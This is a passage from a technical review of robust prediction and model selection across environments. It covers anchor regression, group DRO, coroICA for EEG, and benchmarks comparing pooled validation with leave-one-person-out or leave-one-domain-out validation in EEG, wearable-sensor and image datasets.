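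Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general result. A shift $v$ adds constants to the equations for the inputs, the outcome or the hidden variables, and the effects then spread through the system. For every $b$,

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2\;=\;\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb E_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

The set $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts $v$ for which $vv^\top\preceq\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top$, where $\delta_e$ is the shift in training environment $e$. Roughly, these are shifts in the same directions as the training shifts and up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times their typical size. The result holds because the model is linear, so a shift changes the mean of the residuals but not their variance. Making a shift $\sqrt\gamma$ times larger therefore multiplies the squared mean residual by $\gamma$.

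The guarantee also holds when there are hidden common causes, which break the basic invariance argument. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable $H$ influences both the input and the outcome:

$$X:=A+H+N_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+N_Y,$$

where $A$ is −1 in one training environment and 1 in the other. The causal coefficient is 1, and least squares gives 1.67. In a new environment where $A=1.8$, the mean squared error is 4.66 for least squares and 5 for the causal coefficient. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ uses a coefficient of 1.29 and has an error of 4.28.

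The method also allows the outcome's own mechanism to vary between environments. Suppose the training people use the rating scale identically, but at every level of brain activity half are slower by 1 and half are faster by 1. The mean residual is then $\pm(1-b)$, and the weight on the rating becomes $(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. This weight rises from 2/3 at $\gamma=1$ to 5/6 at $\gamma=4$, because the rating reflects how slow the person is. Causal theory alone could not determine which of the two inputs is safer for new people, but anchor regression weights them according to which mechanism varied in training.

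A large $\gamma$ does not always lead to the causal predictor. According to Bühlmann, it is enough that the environments do not act directly on the outcome or on hidden common causes, and that they vary in at least as many independent ways as there are inputs. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the limit as $\gamma$ grows differs from the causal solution. When Bühlmann's conditions fail, he calls the inputs that keep their weight under a very large $\gamma$ "diluted causal", because they help explain the outcome stably but are not necessarily its causes.

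Anchor regression does not protect against shifts in new directions, and may even increase the error they cause. For example, if only the rating offset varied in training and a new person is slower by 2 at every level of activity, the error is 2.33 with $\gamma=1$ and 3.50 with $\gamma=4$. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) notes that the training data determine the worst-case risk when new shifts stay within the scaled training shifts, but may determine it only partially for shifts in other directions.

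The method is also unaffected by differences between people that do not change averages. Suppose people differ in how strongly their ratings respond to their reaction time, but every variable has mean zero within each person. Then every mean residual is zero, and anchor regression gives the same answer as pooled training for any $\gamma$. DRIG, a later method from 2023, extends the guarantee to shifts in variance as well as in the mean.

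Choosing $\gamma$ means deciding how different new environments may be. An analyst can set it from prior knowledge, or leave out whole environments and choose the value with the lowest worst-case error on them. Bühlmann describes a third option, which is to choose a quantile of the risk across environments to minimise. If the variables and the anchor are jointly normal, anchor regression minimises that quantile when $\gamma$ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the 95% quantile, $\gamma=3.84$. In the example, if offsets in the population were normal with a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma=4$ would minimise the error level that about 95% of people stay below.

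### When some environments are noisier

An invariant predictor can still have very different risks in different environments, as in the earlier case of steady and erratic people, whose reaction times have noise variances of 1 and 10. The table shows which linear predictor each method chooses when everyone in training uses the rating scale the same way ($m=0$), the two groups are equally large and the data are plentiful.

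| Method | Weight on the rating | Steady, $m=0$ | Erratic, $m=0$ | New steady person, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, or anchor regression with any $\gamma$ | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 3.60 |
| Group DRO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4.14 |
| V-REx with a very large penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ideal IRM | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The erratic group always has the higher risk unless brain activity gets no weight, so group DRO chooses the predictor that suits that group best. V-REx goes further, because the risks are equal only when the predictor uses the rating alone. Equalising them therefore removes brain activity, the only cause of the outcome, from the model, which then predicts poorly for a new person who uses the scale differently. IRM keeps the causal predictor but has an error of 10 for erratic people, which is a large loss of accuracy if rating habits never change.

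*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that its method cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise. The method can therefore make predictions equally bad in every environment, and it performed poorly on simulated tasks with unequal noise. In an EEG study, a loose electrode could have a similar effect under group DRO, because the person with the worst recording would have the most influence on the decoder.

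One remedy is to subtract a baseline from each environment's risk before taking the maximum. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) uses the regret, which is the risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed predictor could achieve in that environment. If the noise is additive and the class of predictors is rich enough, the solution no longer depends on the noise levels. In the table's example, minimising the maximum regret reduces the weight on the rating only from 0.91 to 0.79, because the best predictor differs between steady and erratic people.

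Anchor regression avoids much of the problem by treating the two parts of the risk separately. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that anchor regression's guarantee still holds when noise levels differ, with the noise averaged over the training environments. A noisy environment therefore gets no more weight than it has in pooled training. But when environments have few records, noise also affects the estimated mean residuals. If every environment has $n_e$ records, the effective value of $\gamma$ cannot exceed $n_e$, even if the analyst chooses a larger value.

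### Recent extensions

Anchor regression averages the squared mean residuals, so a rare large shift has little influence. In Londschien's example, 90% of the training data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in each direction, so covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma\ge10$, which gives needlessly strong protection against the common ones. Londschien's method, which is still linear, replaces the average with the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=1$ is enough to cover the rare shifts.

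Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) developed anchor boosting for nonlinear problems and applied it to intensive-care records in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. It applies the anchor objective to a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. The guarantee for linear models does not carry over, because a new environment may contain input values that never occurred in training, and the training data do not determine how a nonlinear relation continues there. Trees predict a constant outside the training range, which Londschien and colleagues regard as a conservative way to handle such values.

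Freni and colleagues adapted random forests to minimise the maximum risk across environments. Their simplest version grows ordinary trees and then changes only the values the trees predict to lower that maximum. In one simulation, the squared distance from the true minimax predictor was 2.25 for their forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO. As with group DRO, the guarantee covers mixtures of the training environments. If the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, the guarantee for regret also covers environments whose regression function is a weighted average of those in the training environments.

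Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, obtain a guarantee for nonlinear models against shifts of limited size. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs and reconstructs them, and then apply DRIG to the compressed representation. The guarantee assumes that some transformation of the inputs makes all the causal relations linear, that environments only add shifts to the transformed variables, and that the autoencoder recovers this transformation up to a linear change of coordinates and a constant. It also requires a reference environment without any shift, and there is no obvious way to choose one from a group of volunteers.

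## Does selection across people find models that work better on new people?

A direct test of selection across people starts with a fixed list of candidate models. One rule ranks them by leave-one-subject-out validation and another by pooled validation, using the same people. The test then compares the two winners on people who played no part in training or selection. If $\hat f_{\text{LOSO}}$ and $\hat f_{\text{pool}}$ are the winners and $A$ is accuracy on new people, the benefit of selecting across people is

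$$\Delta = A(\hat f_{\text{LOSO}})-A(\hat f_{\text{pool}}).$$

This is zero whenever both rules choose the same model, however much pooled validation overstates that model's accuracy.

Studies that measure $\Delta$ seem to be rare. EEG researchers often use leave-one-subject-out validation, but mostly to report how accurate a finished method is. Li and colleagues consider testing on unseen people the only valid measure of a clinical decoder's usefulness. A study can test this way and still choose its settings by pooled validation instead of by performance on unseen people.

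### 120 decoders and nine people

The small EEG analysis by Weichwald and Peters comes closest to the direct test. It used recordings from nine people imagining four different movements. Each candidate was a pipeline that separated the electrode signals into components, measured the strength of each component in a frequency band, and passed the results to a classifier. Six ways of separating the signals, four frequency bands and five classifiers gave $6\times4\times5=120$ pipelines.

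Weichwald and Peters used five of the people for selection and kept the other four for testing. They scored every pipeline on the five people by leave-one-subject-out, leave-one-block-out and leave-one-observation-out validation, which hold out one person, one block of trials and one trial at a time. Holding out a block is a harder test than holding out one trial, because neighbouring trials resemble each other. Schroeder et al. (2025) warn that researchers studying brain-computer interfaces sometimes overlook this dependence between trials and so report inflated results.

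Weichwald and Peters compared each scheme's ranking of the 120 pipelines with the pipelines' ranking on the four new people. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They concluded that leave-one-subject-out validation had a slight advantage.

A slight advantage is about what one would expect for this task, because every participant imagined all four movements and every pipeline used the same kind of summary, signal strength in a frequency band. Leakage therefore probably raised most of the pipelines' scores by similar amounts, which would leave their ranking much the same. Selection across people could help more in a diagnostic task. The ADHD comparison described earlier suggests this, but it does not measure $\Delta$ cleanly, because Geethapriya and Pattabiraman also used held-out children to choose their networks' settings.

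The evidence from the 120 pipelines is also weak. The analysis used only one of the 126 ways to divide nine people into groups of five and four, and it gave no margin of error for the difference between the validation schemes. The number of pipelines does little to make up for this, because all were tested on the same four people and many differed only in the classifier.

As a rough illustration, suppose the difference in accuracy between two pipelines varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average difference over four people then has a standard error of 2.5 points, so an advantage of one or two points would be too small to detect reliably. The same variation makes it hard to select the better pipeline. If one is truly better by 1 point on average and the differences are normally distributed, leave-one-subject-out scores from five people rank it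 higher only 67% of the time, compared with 92% for 50 people.

Such work often uses data from nine people. In the survey by Li and colleagues, ten of the reviewed methods used the same public dataset of nine people imagining four movements, and only one used a public dataset of 109 people.

Rank correlation is also an indirect measure of selection, since a laboratory uses only the pipeline at the top of the list. Suppose five pipelines have accuracies of 60%, 58%, 50%, 40% and 30% on new people. A rule that swaps the first two and orders the rest correctly has a rank correlation of 0.8 (Kendall's version, which is based on how many pairs are in the right order), but it selects the 58% pipeline. Another rule selects the best pipeline but puts the other four in reverse order, so its correlation is only −0.2. A better correlation over 120 pipelines may therefore come from ordering the poor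 ones correctly, which doesn't help a laboratory choose a decoder.

### Separating signals in a way that carries over

Subject labels can also help before any classifier is trained. As explained earlier, separating the sources that mix at the EEG electrodes can recover a stable relation to behaviour. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to separate them by finding combinations of the electrode signals that are statistically independent of each other. *Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise* (Pfister, Weichwald and colleagues, 2018) introduced coroICA, a version that uses the subject labels to find one separation for everybody, including people outside the training data.

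The model for the electrode signals at time $i$ is

$$X_i = A\,S_i + H_i.$$

The vector $S_i$ contains the independent sources, and the matrix $A$ describes how they mix at the electrodes. $A$ is the same for all people. The term $H_i$ is noise that may be correlated across electrodes and may differ between people, but its covariance stays constant within a person. For two moments $k$ and $l$ in the same person's recording, that covariance cancels:

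$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_k)-\mathrm{Cov}(X_l)=A\big(\mathrm{Cov}(S_k)-\mathrm{Cov}(S_l)\big)A^\top .$$

The sources are independent, so the matrix in the large brackets is diagonal. The algorithm divides each person's recording into short periods, computes these differences within each person, and searches for one matrix $V$ that makes $V(\mathrm{Cov}(X_k)-\mathrm{Cov}(X_l))V^\top$ as close to diagonal as possible for all the differences together. If the strengths of the sources change over time, and no two change in proportion, the only solution is the inverse of $A$, apart from the order and scale of the components.

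A case with two electrodes shows why the labels matter. Let each electrode pick up exactly one source, so that no unmixing is needed, and let this person's noise have variance 1 at both electrodes and covariance 0.8 between them. The source variances are 4 and 1 in the first half of the recording and 1 and 3 in the second. The covariance matrices of the recorded signals are then

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0.8\\0.8&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&4\end{pmatrix},$$

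and their difference is diagonal, with entries 3 and −2. This agrees with the truth that the electrodes already separate the sources. A method that makes the two covariance matrices themselves diagonal has to remove the 0.8, and it does so by combining the electrodes. It adapts to this person's noise, which the next person doesn't share. Taking differences between people wouldn't work either, because their noise differs and would not cancel.

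In simulations with 22 signals and ten groups, the competing methods separated the signals less accurately as the group noise became stronger, while coroICA lost little accuracy. Without this noise, coroICA did about as well as the others.

Pfister and colleagues then tested coroICA on two EEG datasets. In one, eight people shifted their attention to one of six directions without moving their eyes. In the other, nine people imagined four movements. The researchers learned the separation from every possible training group, of every size, and applied it each time to the remaining people. Components from coroICA became more stable on held-out people as the training group grew. Components from the established methods showed no clear trend.

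Stability alone was a poor guide, however. In an earlier version of the experiment, random combinations of the electrodes were also quite stable on new people, because they don't depend on the training data, but they carried less information about the task. A classifier was trained on labelled trials from the held-out person, using components learned from other people. It was more accurate with the new method's components than with random ones or those from ordinary ICA.

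The final version held out the test people completely by also training the classifier only on the training people. Here coroICA was competitive with the other methods, and its average lead in accuracy grew with the number of training people. Pfister and colleagues explain that with few people it is hard to tell a shared source from one person's noise. They also report that accuracy depends heavily on the classifier used after the separation, and that methods which use the task labels to find components may be preferable if only accuracy matters.

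The assumption that $A$ is the same for everybody is strong, because skulls, brains and cap placement all differ. The assumption of constant noise is also strong, because a loosening electrode would violate it. The results on held-out people suggest that the model is close enough to be useful on these two datasets, which include 17 people in total. These results concern a way of building features and don't show whether leave-one-subject-out validation would have selected coroICA from several candidates.

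### Removing identity from the features

Neural networks can learn their features and their classifier together, and many EEG methods use subject labels to influence what they learn. Li and colleagues sort these methods into families. Feature alignment makes the statistics of the features similar from person to person. Adversarial learning adds a second network that predicts whose signal it is, and trains the features to make that prediction fail. Disentanglement splits the signal into a part about the task and a part about the person. Contrastive learning makes the features of records with the same label more similar across people, and meta-learning simulates the move to a new person during training.

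The motive for selecting across people is that networks learn to identify people even when they aren't trained to. In one experiment in the survey, a network trained in the ordinary way became steadily better at identifying people as training went on. In another, the features for emotion recognition clustered by person instead of by emotion.

Removing identity completely can be harmful, though, when each person has only one label. If everybody in the training data is either ill or healthy throughout, the label $Y$ is a function of the person's identity $I$. For any features $\Phi$ computed from the signal, the information they carry about the label cannot exceed the information they carry about identity:

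$$\mathrm{MI}(\Phi;Y)\le \mathrm{MI}(\Phi;I),$$

where $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information. Features that reveal nothing about who the person is therefore reveal nothing about the diagnosis in the training data. A method can avoid this conflict by hiding identity only among people with the same diagnosis. Tasks such as imagined movement don't have the problem when everyone contributes every label equally often.

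Many of these EEG methods use unlabelled recordings from the new person during training, which makes the problem easier than domain generalisation. Li and colleagues call this domain adaptation. Gains from adaptation are weak evidence of how well a decoder will work on a new person from the first trial.

### Sixteen training methods on wearable sensors

*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared pooled training with 15 other methods when no data from the test people were available. The task was mostly to recognise activities from body-worn sensors. All six datasets in the benchmark have a version in which the test people are new, though it also tests changes of sensor position, dataset and time.

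| Dataset | Signals | People | Classes | People per environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS | Motion of torso, arms and legs | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| USC-HAD | Motion at the hip | 14 | 12 | 2 to 4 |
| UCI-HAR | Smartphone motion | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| PAMAP2 | Motion of wrist, chest and ankle | 9 | 12 | 2 or 3 |
| EMG | Electrical activity of muscles | 36 | 6 | 9 |
| WESAD | Heart, skin, breathing and other chest signals | 15 | 4 (emotional states) | 3 or 4 |

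The researchers divided the people in each dataset into four or five groups, trained on all groups but one, and tested on the group left out. They tried each method with 20 combinations of settings and two network designs, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained 88,320 networks across all the benchmark's tasks.

No method did best everywhere, and the best alternative to pooled training varied by dataset. With convolutional networks and pooled validation, pooled training ranked 11th of the 16 methods overall, though that ranking also includes tasks without new people. On DSADS, 13 of the 15 alternatives had a higher F1 score than pooled training. F1 combines the share of an activity's cases that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

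| Method | How it uses the environments | F1 score on DSADS |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Ignores them | 80.1 |
| V-REx | Penalises differences in risk | 81.6 |
| DANN | Hides the environment from the features (adversarial) | 82.9 |
| Group DRO | Minimises the highest training risk | 83.5 |
| CORAL | Aligns the covariances of the features | 84.3 |
| MLDG | Rehearses the shift (meta-learning) | 31.9 |

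CORAL's lead is useful, but it was measured on only eight people, and the choice of network made as much difference. On the same dataset, the best transformer beat the best convolutional network by 4 points of accuracy. The overall rankings also changed with the type of network. ERM++, an improved version of pooled training, ranked first with convolutional networks and 14th with transformers, while LAG, a method designed for activity recognition, moved from 12th to third. Lu and colleagues recommend CORAL or Fish, which aligns the gradients of different environments, when it is unclear which method to use. They acknowledge that 20 combinations of settings may be too few for methods that are sensitive to them, which may explain MLDG's collapse.

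V-REx was sensitive to record length, an apparently minor choice. On muscle signals with periods of time as environments, its accuracy was 13 points below that of pooled training when each record contained 100 measurements, and slightly above it when each contained 500. Group DRO stayed within 2 points of pooled training throughout. Beating pooled training in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that either method will do so in another.

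### What better selection could have gained

*HAROOD* tests models on new people, but its main selection rule doesn't. That rule, pooled validation, fits models on 80% of the data from the training groups and uses the other 20% to choose the settings. Lu and colleagues note that most studies of activity recognition do the same. Their second rule, oracle selection, chooses the settings that do best on the test group itself. It can't be used in practice, but it shows how much could be gained by choosing better settings.

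The oracle was nearly 2 percentage points more accurate than pooled validation. Leave-one-environment-out validation chooses from the same settings, so it could have improved accuracy by at most about 2 points on average, and probably by less, because the oracle also benefits from chance differences in the test data. This average covers all the benchmark's tasks, and selection may matter more for some of the tasks that test on new people. The methods ranked in largely the same order under both rules, though pooled training rose from 11th to eighth for convolutional networks.

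This bound applies to choosing the settings of a given method and network. Choosing between networks could gain more, as the 4-point difference on DSADS shows, but only if validation on held-out people identifies the better network, which the benchmark does not establish.

Its environments are also groups of people, so they differ less than individuals do. If a characteristic has variance 1 between people, its average over a random group of nine has variance $1/9$. Any method that learns from differences between environments can then use only a small part of the variation between people.

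The reaction-time example gives an idea of the loss. Suppose the offset $m$ in people's ratings has mean 0 and variance 1, and there are many training people. Anchor regression with $\gamma=4$ penalises the part of the variation that lies between environments four times as heavily as the rest. With groups of $g$ people as environments, the weight on the rating is

$$b=\frac{1}{2+\big(1-\tfrac1g\big)+\tfrac{4}{g}}=\frac{1}{3+3/g}.$$

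| Environment | Weight on the rating |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.17 |
| Two people | 0.22 |
| Nine people | 0.30 |
| None (pooled training) | 0.33 |

With groups of nine, anchor regression performs almost the same as pooled training, even though the people differ just as much. Small differences between methods on the EMG dataset would therefore be weak evidence about methods that treat each person as an environment, as some hospital models do by using patient identity as the anchor. But a small group provides less data for estimating its risk or averages.

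### Good fits that do not transfer

Selection can also go wrong when researchers fit a separate model to each person and then combine the results. *Evolution With Purpose* (2026) studied simulations of whole-brain activity in which an evolutionary search fits the parameters to each person's data. It tested transfer by averaging the parameters of all but one person, after trimming extreme values, and measuring how well the averaged model matched the person left out.

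A simple baseline and an unconstrained search over many parameters both fitted individuals competitively, but their averaged parameters often scored zero for fitness on the people left out. Searches that adjusted the parameters in planned stages kept much more of their performance on those people. Someone choosing a search method by its fit to individuals would have missed this difference, which appeared in the leave-one-subject-out test.

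The failure could occur even if the people's brains were similar. Suppose that a model's behaviour depends only on the product of two parameters, which should be 1 for everybody. The search may settle on 4 and ¼ for one person and on ¼ and 4 for another. Both fits are perfect, but each parameter averages 2.125, giving a product of about 4.5. Staged searches may help by leading everyone to similar parameters. When parameters are averaged across people, leaving out a person tests the whole procedure of fitting and averaging, so a low score may result from the averaging.

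A laboratory can also select the people it trains on, for example by keeping only volunteers who control a brain-computer interface well, since their signals are clearer. *Beyond Within Subject Performance* examined this for networks trained first on other people's EEG and then on labelled data from the new user. Across three datasets, the number of people in the first stage mattered more than their skill with the interface, and increasing that number about tenfold raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The result applies to decoders that receive some data from their user, but it is a reason to be wary of discarding difficult subjects to get a cleaner training set.

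## Does leaving out whole domains choose better models in image and text benchmarks?

Researchers have used image benchmarks to compare two rules for selecting models directly, a comparison mostly missing from studies of people. They select from the same candidate settings once by pooled validation and once by leaving out whole environments, then test both selections on an environment that neither rule has used. The environments, or domains, are picture styles, camera locations or product categories. On most benchmarks the two rules select about equally good models. Leaving out domains helped in one study of simple classifiers and did badly on one artificial dataset.

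### DomainBed

By 2020, new methods for domain generalisation were appearing every year. Papers tested them on different datasets and often did not explain how they had chosen settings such as the learning rate, so some choices may have relied on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, with its own assumptions about new domains, and that a method is incomplete without a rule for doing so. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets under the same procedure. They held out each domain in turn for testing and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They ran the study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

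In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules: pooled validation on a fifth of the images from each training domain, leave-one-domain-out validation, and selection on a sample from the test domain. The third only indicates how much a better rule might gain. After leave-one-domain-out validation, they retrained the network on all the training domains with the best settings. The table shows the test-domain accuracy (in %) of pooled training.

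| Dataset | Domains | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Selection on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three relations between colour and label | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, photos | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
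| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | Six picture styles | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the 3.2-point gap between the first two rules. Without it, pooled validation is still ahead for all nine training methods, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. These are not nine independent tests, because the methods share the same six datasets. For pooled training, half of the remaining gap comes from PACS. We would also expect small gaps if most of these datasets contain few harmful shifts.

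DomainBed became a turning point mainly because it showed that no training method beat pooled training by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules. The selection rule could also make a method appear to succeed. On the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was right 65.2% of the time and pooled training 30.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings on the test domain. With pooled validation, both scored about 10%.

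### Why Colored MNIST defeats the rule

In Colored MNIST, shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour matches the label for 90%, 80% or 10% of digits, depending on the domain. Keeping one domain for testing leaves two for training. Leave-one-domain-out validation then holds out one of those two, so each network trains on a single domain, and in every domain colour predicts the label better than shape does.

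When the test domain is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time, the training domains are those where it matches 80% and 10% of the time. A network trained only on the 80% domain learns to use colour, which is right 10% of the time in the 10% domain. A network trained only on the 10% domain learns to reverse the colour, which is right 20% of the time in the 80% domain. The average validation score is 15%. A network that has learned nothing would score 50%, so settings that make a network learn badly get higher validation scores. This probably explains why the selected networks did no better than chance even after retraining on both domains.

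Pooled validation avoids this problem because the network trains on both domains together. Colour matches the label in 45% of the mixture, so it is almost useless for predicting the label. The network learns shape instead, and models that use shape score higher in validation. The table shows the calculation for each test domain and the accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for pooled training.

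| Colour matches label in test domain | In the two training domains | Average score of colour when one domain is left out | Best score of colour on both together | Test accuracy, pooled validation | Test accuracy, leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 15% | 55% | 72.7% | 46.0% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 10% | 50% | 73.2% | 46.6% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 85% | 85% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

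In the last row, both rules fail. Colour works in both training domains, so leaving one of them out does not expose the weakness.

The failure in the first two rows comes from having only two training domains. With three, each network would train on at least two domains and could learn that colour is unreliable. This failure is therefore weak evidence against leaving out domains on the other six datasets, which all have at least three.

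### A gain with simple classifiers

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, found the opposite of DomainBed's result. They suspected that 20 combinations of settings and three repetitions were too few to tune deep networks, and that noise had hidden the advantage of leaving out domains. To reduce the noise, they took fixed image features from a network trained on unlabelled pictures and trained only a linear classifier on those features. The classifier had one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and they searched a very wide range of values for it.

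They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Suppose the $n$ training domains are independent draws from a distribution of domains, each with $m$ examples, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;2\big[\mathcal R_{n}(\mathcal F)+\mathcal R_{mn}(\mathcal F)\big]+3\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\Big).$$

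Here $R(f)$ is the average risk on new domains and $\hat R(f)$ is the average error on the training data. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_k(\mathcal F)$ measures how well models in the class can fit $k$ random labels. Adding images to each domain shrinks the terms with $mn$ but not the terms with $n$, which shrink only when domains are added. A model for new domains should therefore be simpler than a model for known ones. Pooled validation tests on known domains, so it will tend to select a model that is too complex.

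The bound supports this argument only qualitatively. With three training domains and $\delta=0.05$, the $1/\sqrt n$ part of its last term is 2.35, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1. The experiment is better evidence. The table shows average accuracy (in %) on the test domains. The inputs are raw pixels for Rotated MNIST and features from the larger of two networks for the other datasets. SVIRO consists of computer-generated pictures of the back seats of ten car models.

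| Dataset | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| PACS | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| VLCS | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| Office-Home | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| SVIRO | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 38.8 | 45.4 |

With the smaller feature network, leaving out domains again gained 1.4 to 4.0 points on PACS, SVIRO and Terra Incognita, and lost at most 0.2 points on the other benchmarks. Leaving out domains also selected simpler models, as the theory predicts. On Terra Incognita with the larger feature network, the selected penalty was typically about 250 times as strong as under pooled validation.

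Li, Gouk and Hospedales consider this result decisive. It is fairly strong evidence when the only choice is a single penalty on fixed features, but deep networks have several settings that interact, and laboratories also have to deal with noise from training them. They also found that nearly the same penalty was best for the average test domain and for the worst one. This suggests that someone worried about the worst case may not need a special score that rewards uniform performance.

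### A rule fixed before the test

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested such scores on deep networks. The first of two studies used PACS and a text dataset of product reviews. The text task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the four domains are books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. For each test domain, the other three served for training, and the score of a combination of settings was

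$$\tfrac12\,(\text{mean accuracy on the left-out domains})+\tfrac12\,(\text{lowest accuracy on a left-out domain}).$$

Zaveri compared this score with pooled validation under two search procedures: random search and particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best settings found so far. Each search examined 100 candidates, and Zaveri repeated each ten times. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, on the test domains.

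| Dataset | Search | Pooled validation | Mean-and-minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Particle swarm | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| PACS | Random | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Product reviews | Particle swarm | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| Product reviews | Random | 82.9% | 82.5% |

In the main comparison, which used the particle swarm, the difference on PACS was −0.12 points (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83). On the reviews it was −0.34 points (−0.65 to −0.05), so the new score was slightly worse there. Accuracy on the worst test domain was almost the same under both scores. The new score also required three training runs per candidate instead of one. Giving the mean three quarters of the weight produced a small gain on PACS that could be due to chance, and a slightly larger loss on the reviews.

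Trying one score after another on the same test domains would eventually produce a winner by luck, so the second study separated designing a rule from testing it. Zaveri prepared 64 combinations of six settings and measured how all of them performed on the test domains of VLCS and Office-Home. These results led to a two-step rule:

1. Keep the 16 combinations with the best pooled validation scores.
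2. Among these, choose the combination $c$ with the highest value of

$$\frac13\sum_{s=1}^{3}\Big[\bar A_s(c)-\mathrm{SD}_e\big(A_{e,s}(c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_{e,s}(c)$ is the accuracy on training domain $e$ of a network trained on the other training domains, $\bar A_s(c)$ is its average over the domains, and $s$ indexes three runs with different random starting points. Among the settings that do well in pooled validation, the rule favours those that also do well on every left-out domain.

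Zaveri settled on this rule before training any network on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, which together provide 14 test domains. On average, it did 0.44 points better than pooled validation on Terra Incognita and 0.25 points worse on SVIRO. With the two datasets weighted equally, the difference was +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better on five test domains and worse on nine, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points for one car model.

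The study found no reliable benefit, but it does not show that the two rules are equally good, since the interval includes a gain of almost a point and a loss of more than half a point. The count of wins and losses adds little evidence, because if each rule were equally likely to win on each domain, the new rule would lose on nine or more of 14 about 21% of the time. Weighting domains equally instead of datasets changes the average difference to −0.05 points.

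The study also tested only one rule and one type of network, and trained for only 200 steps. This may be why the results differ from those of Li, Gouk and Hospedales, who found gains of 6.6 and 1.9 points on the same two datasets. Short training limits overfitting, so pooled validation was less likely to select an overly complex model. Zaveri's first step also removed any simple model with a mediocre pooled score.

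### Why good scores on left-out domains may not carry over

For all 14 test domains, Zaveri's rule selected settings that scored better on the left-out training domains than the settings selected by pooled validation, but its settings did better on only five of the test domains themselves. The paper suggests several possible reasons but does not claim to have established any of them.

**Validation runs train on one fewer domain.** With three training domains, validation compares settings using networks trained on only two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. If the complexity term in the bound above that depends on the number of domains $n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as it typically does for linear models, it is about 22% larger with two domains than with three. For SVIRO, where validation trains on eight domains instead of nine, the difference is only 6%. The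 new rule still lost on seven of SVIRO's ten domains, so the missing domain is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

**Scores from only a few domains are noisy.** A standard deviation estimated from three accuracies is typically wrong by about half its size, and a minimum depends on one accuracy alone. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours settings that did well by chance. Training adds more noise. When Zaveri retrained a network with the same settings but a different random start, its accuracy on a Terra Incognita test domain typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, which of the two selections was better depended on the random start.

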